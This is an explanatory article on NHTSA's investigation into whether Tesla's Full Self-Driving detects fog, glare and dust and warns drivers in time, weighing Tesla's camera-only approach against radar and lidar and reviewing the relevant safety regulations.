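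If the driver can see only 100 metres into the fog, an alert at the fog's edge comes too late unless the car has already slowed to about 73 km/h. A useful system would therefore react when the fog first comes into view, or slow the car while the driver prepares to take over. This explains why NHTSA starts timing when the obscuring condition becomes visible and asks whether FSD brakes or steers as it disengages.

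An accuracy score on altered still images can't replace these measurements. A detector might find 90% of cars in foggy pictures because most of the cars are close to the camera, even if it finds none beyond 80 metres. Fog and dust obscure distant objects most, and a fast car has to detect those early. The score also doesn't show whether errors happen in consecutive frames. A detector that misses a vehicle in one frame out of ten may do little harm, while one with the same average accuracy that misses it for three seconds in a row could cause a crash.

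Fauzan and Surya measured the visibility at which a model starts to decline to answer, and Possenti and colleagues' toolkit marks the frames in which a simulated fault begins and ends. A tester could combine these ideas in moving scenes and record how many seconds a system takes to detect each fault, though this test would not include the driver.

### When an alert is easy to ignore

A driver gets no warning when a visibility detector misses fog, and may learn to ignore the detector if it reports fog on a clear road. False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones because most driving takes place in clear conditions.

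Suppose visibility is too poor for the cameras during 100 of every 100,000 seconds of driving. A detector that recognises 95% of the bad seconds and wrongly flags 1% of the clear ones will flag 95 bad seconds and 999 clear ones, so about nine in ten of its warnings will be false. Raising the detector's threshold would remove many of these false warnings, but some real warnings would then be late or missing.

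This may explain two kinds of change that NHTSA is examining. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether these changes made the system miss more real cases. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen is also less likely to notice it. Data are needed to determine which effect was larger, and NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the decision.

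The same warning may also work differently depending on what drivers have been led to expect, since a driver who believes FSD can handle any conditions has little reason to take over when the road ahead is no longer visible. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla claimed in one post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote in another that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a video with a caption about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

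In a separate letter during the first stage, NHTSA told Tesla it was concerned that one function might encourage drowsy or impaired drivers to use FSD. FSD is a Level 2 system on SAE's scale of driving automation, so the driver must supervise it continuously. An alert that gives an attentive driver enough time to react may be useless to a drowsy one.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument is that adding radar can make a car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* quotes messages in which Musk told the journalist Fred Lambert that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". If a camera shows an empty road and a crude radar reports an obstacle, the software has to choose between them. Relying on the radar could make the car brake for a metal sign or a bridge, but ignoring it would make the radar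 pointless.

The argument has some merit. When the camera images were dark, BEVFusion did slightly worse than lidar alone, though still far better than cameras alone. Musk's objection also depends on the quality of the radar. In the same messages, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Lambert replied that it did, and reports that Musk didn't respond to that point.

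According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" software eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the driving network receives the sensor's measurements before the camera's processor turns them into an ordinary picture. NHTSA has asked for a technical description.

If Full Self-Driving reads the sensor directly, it could recover some detail in glare. Suppose two areas of a scene produce 600 and 100 units on a 14-bit sensor, whose maximum is 16,383, and glare adds 12,000 units to both. The sensor records 12,600 and 12,100. A processor that turns everything above 12,000 white would erase the 500-unit difference, but a network that reads the sensor directly would still receive it.

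The benefit is smaller if the processor doesn't clip bright areas. Under the usual tone curve, the two values become about 226 and 222 on the 256-level scale, so they still differ. The sensor's values are far more precise, but if each unit is one electron, shot noise of about 110 units hides most of the extra precision. Stronger glare would still saturate both areas. The camera would then need a shorter exposure, which would make shaded areas darker and noisier.

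Photon counting might therefore reduce the effect of glare, but saying it "eliminates" glare is too strong, because the sensor can still saturate. It would help less in thick fog or dust, where little light from a distant object reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla which cars have the capability and whether it would have improved detection in each of the crashes.

Tesla's release notes for FSD 13.2.1, from December 2024, mention improved camera cleaning and handling of blocked views. In November 2026 the company began to release version 15, described in *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Its new image-processing network learned from millions of internet videos, and Tesla says that speed control adapts better to bad weather. The company also claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of safety-critical events that require the driver to intervene. It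 has not explained how it calculated this, so the figure can't be used to judge performance in fog or glare.

Two other changes in version 15 could affect how drivers respond to alerts. It monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles, and it adds a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications. The newspaper doesn't say whether the quiet mode affects warnings about poor visibility.

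The broader case for FSD rests on crash rates. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 699,000 miles for the average American car. Teslas that people drove themselves, with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on, went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. Comparing FSD with these Teslas is fairer, and reduces its advantage from more than seven times to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. The comparison could still favor FSD if drivers choose to use it on easier roads.

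An overall crash rate can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. If 1% of FSD's miles were in glare, fog or dust and crashes per mile were ten times as common there, its overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than if visibility made no difference. FSD could therefore be safer than human drivers on average and still have the defect that NHTSA alleges. The agency has asked for the miles driven in each mode, but not in poor visibility, so the answers may not be enough to calculate the crash rate in those conditions.

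Musk wrote that the cameras had particular difficulty identifying small animals on dark roads, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS.

### The case for radar and lidar

Neither radar nor lidar depends on sunlight, so both can work when a low sun overwhelms a camera. Fog and dust scatter car radar very little, because its waves are about 4 mm long, which is hundreds of times the radius of a fog droplet and far longer than a grain of airborne dust. Lidar uses infrared light with a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, which fog scatters much as it scatters visible light. Radar is therefore the better backup in fog, but lidar can supply more detail in glare or darkness.

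A second sensor, such as radar, could plausibly have helped in some of the crashes, especially where FSD never detected a vehicle ahead. Large metal vehicles reflect radar well, but pedestrians reflect much less of it. Older car radars also had trouble distinguishing a stationary vehicle from signs and other roadside objects, so many systems ignored reflections from stationary objects.

Crashes involving earlier Teslas show that radar alone doesn't guarantee a car will avoid an obstacle. Around 2021, NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Tesla had only just begun to remove radar then, so most of the cars in the early crashes probably still had it.

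The investigation may still produce better evidence. During its first stage, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. It also wants any poor-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 change to cameras. Comparing the same cars with and without radar would be far more informative than arguing from physics.

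Electrek thinks the document "almost certainly" shows that radar catches situations that cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title and acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla and the agency knows what the document contains. Electrek also says that Musk privately admitted that radar and cameras together are safer. In the messages it quotes, he said this only about high-resolution radar and said that ordinary radar would lower safety.

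### The state of the case

The case had no known outcome as of December 2026. No recall was known, and NHTSA had not publicly concluded that FSD has a safety defect. The agency's latest known document, NHTSA (2026), dates from August and gives Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false detections. Other answers were due on 12 August.

Neither NHTSA nor Tesla seems to dispute that nine crashes are under investigation, or that Tesla changed the degradation detection system. NHTSA's account of the late and missing alerts draws on crash data and material from Tesla, which makes it stronger evidence than a complaint from drivers. But the finding is preliminary, and the agency describes it as raising concerns. More evidence would be needed to show that an earlier alert would have prevented any particular crash, or that the current software has the same weakness.

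In a later crash, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part.

### Rules on blocked sensors and poor visibility

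No American safety standard sets a maximum delay for an alert from a system like FSD, so NHTSA's case depends on whether the system poses an unreasonable risk. International rules deal with degraded sensors more directly, but how strict they are depends on whether the driver is supposed to be watching the road.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, during which the driver may stop watching the road. The manufacturer has to declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users, and a testing body checks this distance. For a system limited to 60 km/h, the distance must be at least 46 metres. The system must also detect conditions that shorten its range and compensate for them, for instance by slowing down, refusing to switch on or handing control back to the driver. After it asks the driver to take over, it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds for a response before it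 starts bringing the car to a safe stop. An alert immediately before a crash would not meet this requirement, but the regulation doesn't apply to FSD, which is a supervised system.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems that need constant supervision, such as FSD. Manufacturers must describe the conditions in which their system is designed to work. The system must try to detect when it reaches the limits of those conditions, inform the driver and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. The regulation leaves more to the driver than Regulation 157 does, and it sets no single visibility level at which every system must stop assisting. The United States has not adopted either regulation.

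The American standard FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, covers automatic emergency braking and, as issued, takes effect for most new cars in September 2029. A car must continuously check the braking system for malfunctions, including those caused only by a blocked sensor, and warn the driver with a light if it finds one. This is the closest American rule to requiring degradation detection, but it doesn't cover FSD's steering or route.

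ISO 21448, an international engineering standard, covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera working as designed but failing to detect a car in glare. Developers who follow it identify such triggering conditions, estimate the risk, improve the system and test it, then look for dangerous conditions they hadn't thought of. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it doesn't specify how far away a car must detect objects in fog or how soon it must warn the driver.

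FMVSS 127 requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. However, the official tests exclude rain and any fog, smoke or airborne particles that affect visibility. They also exclude driving towards the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction.
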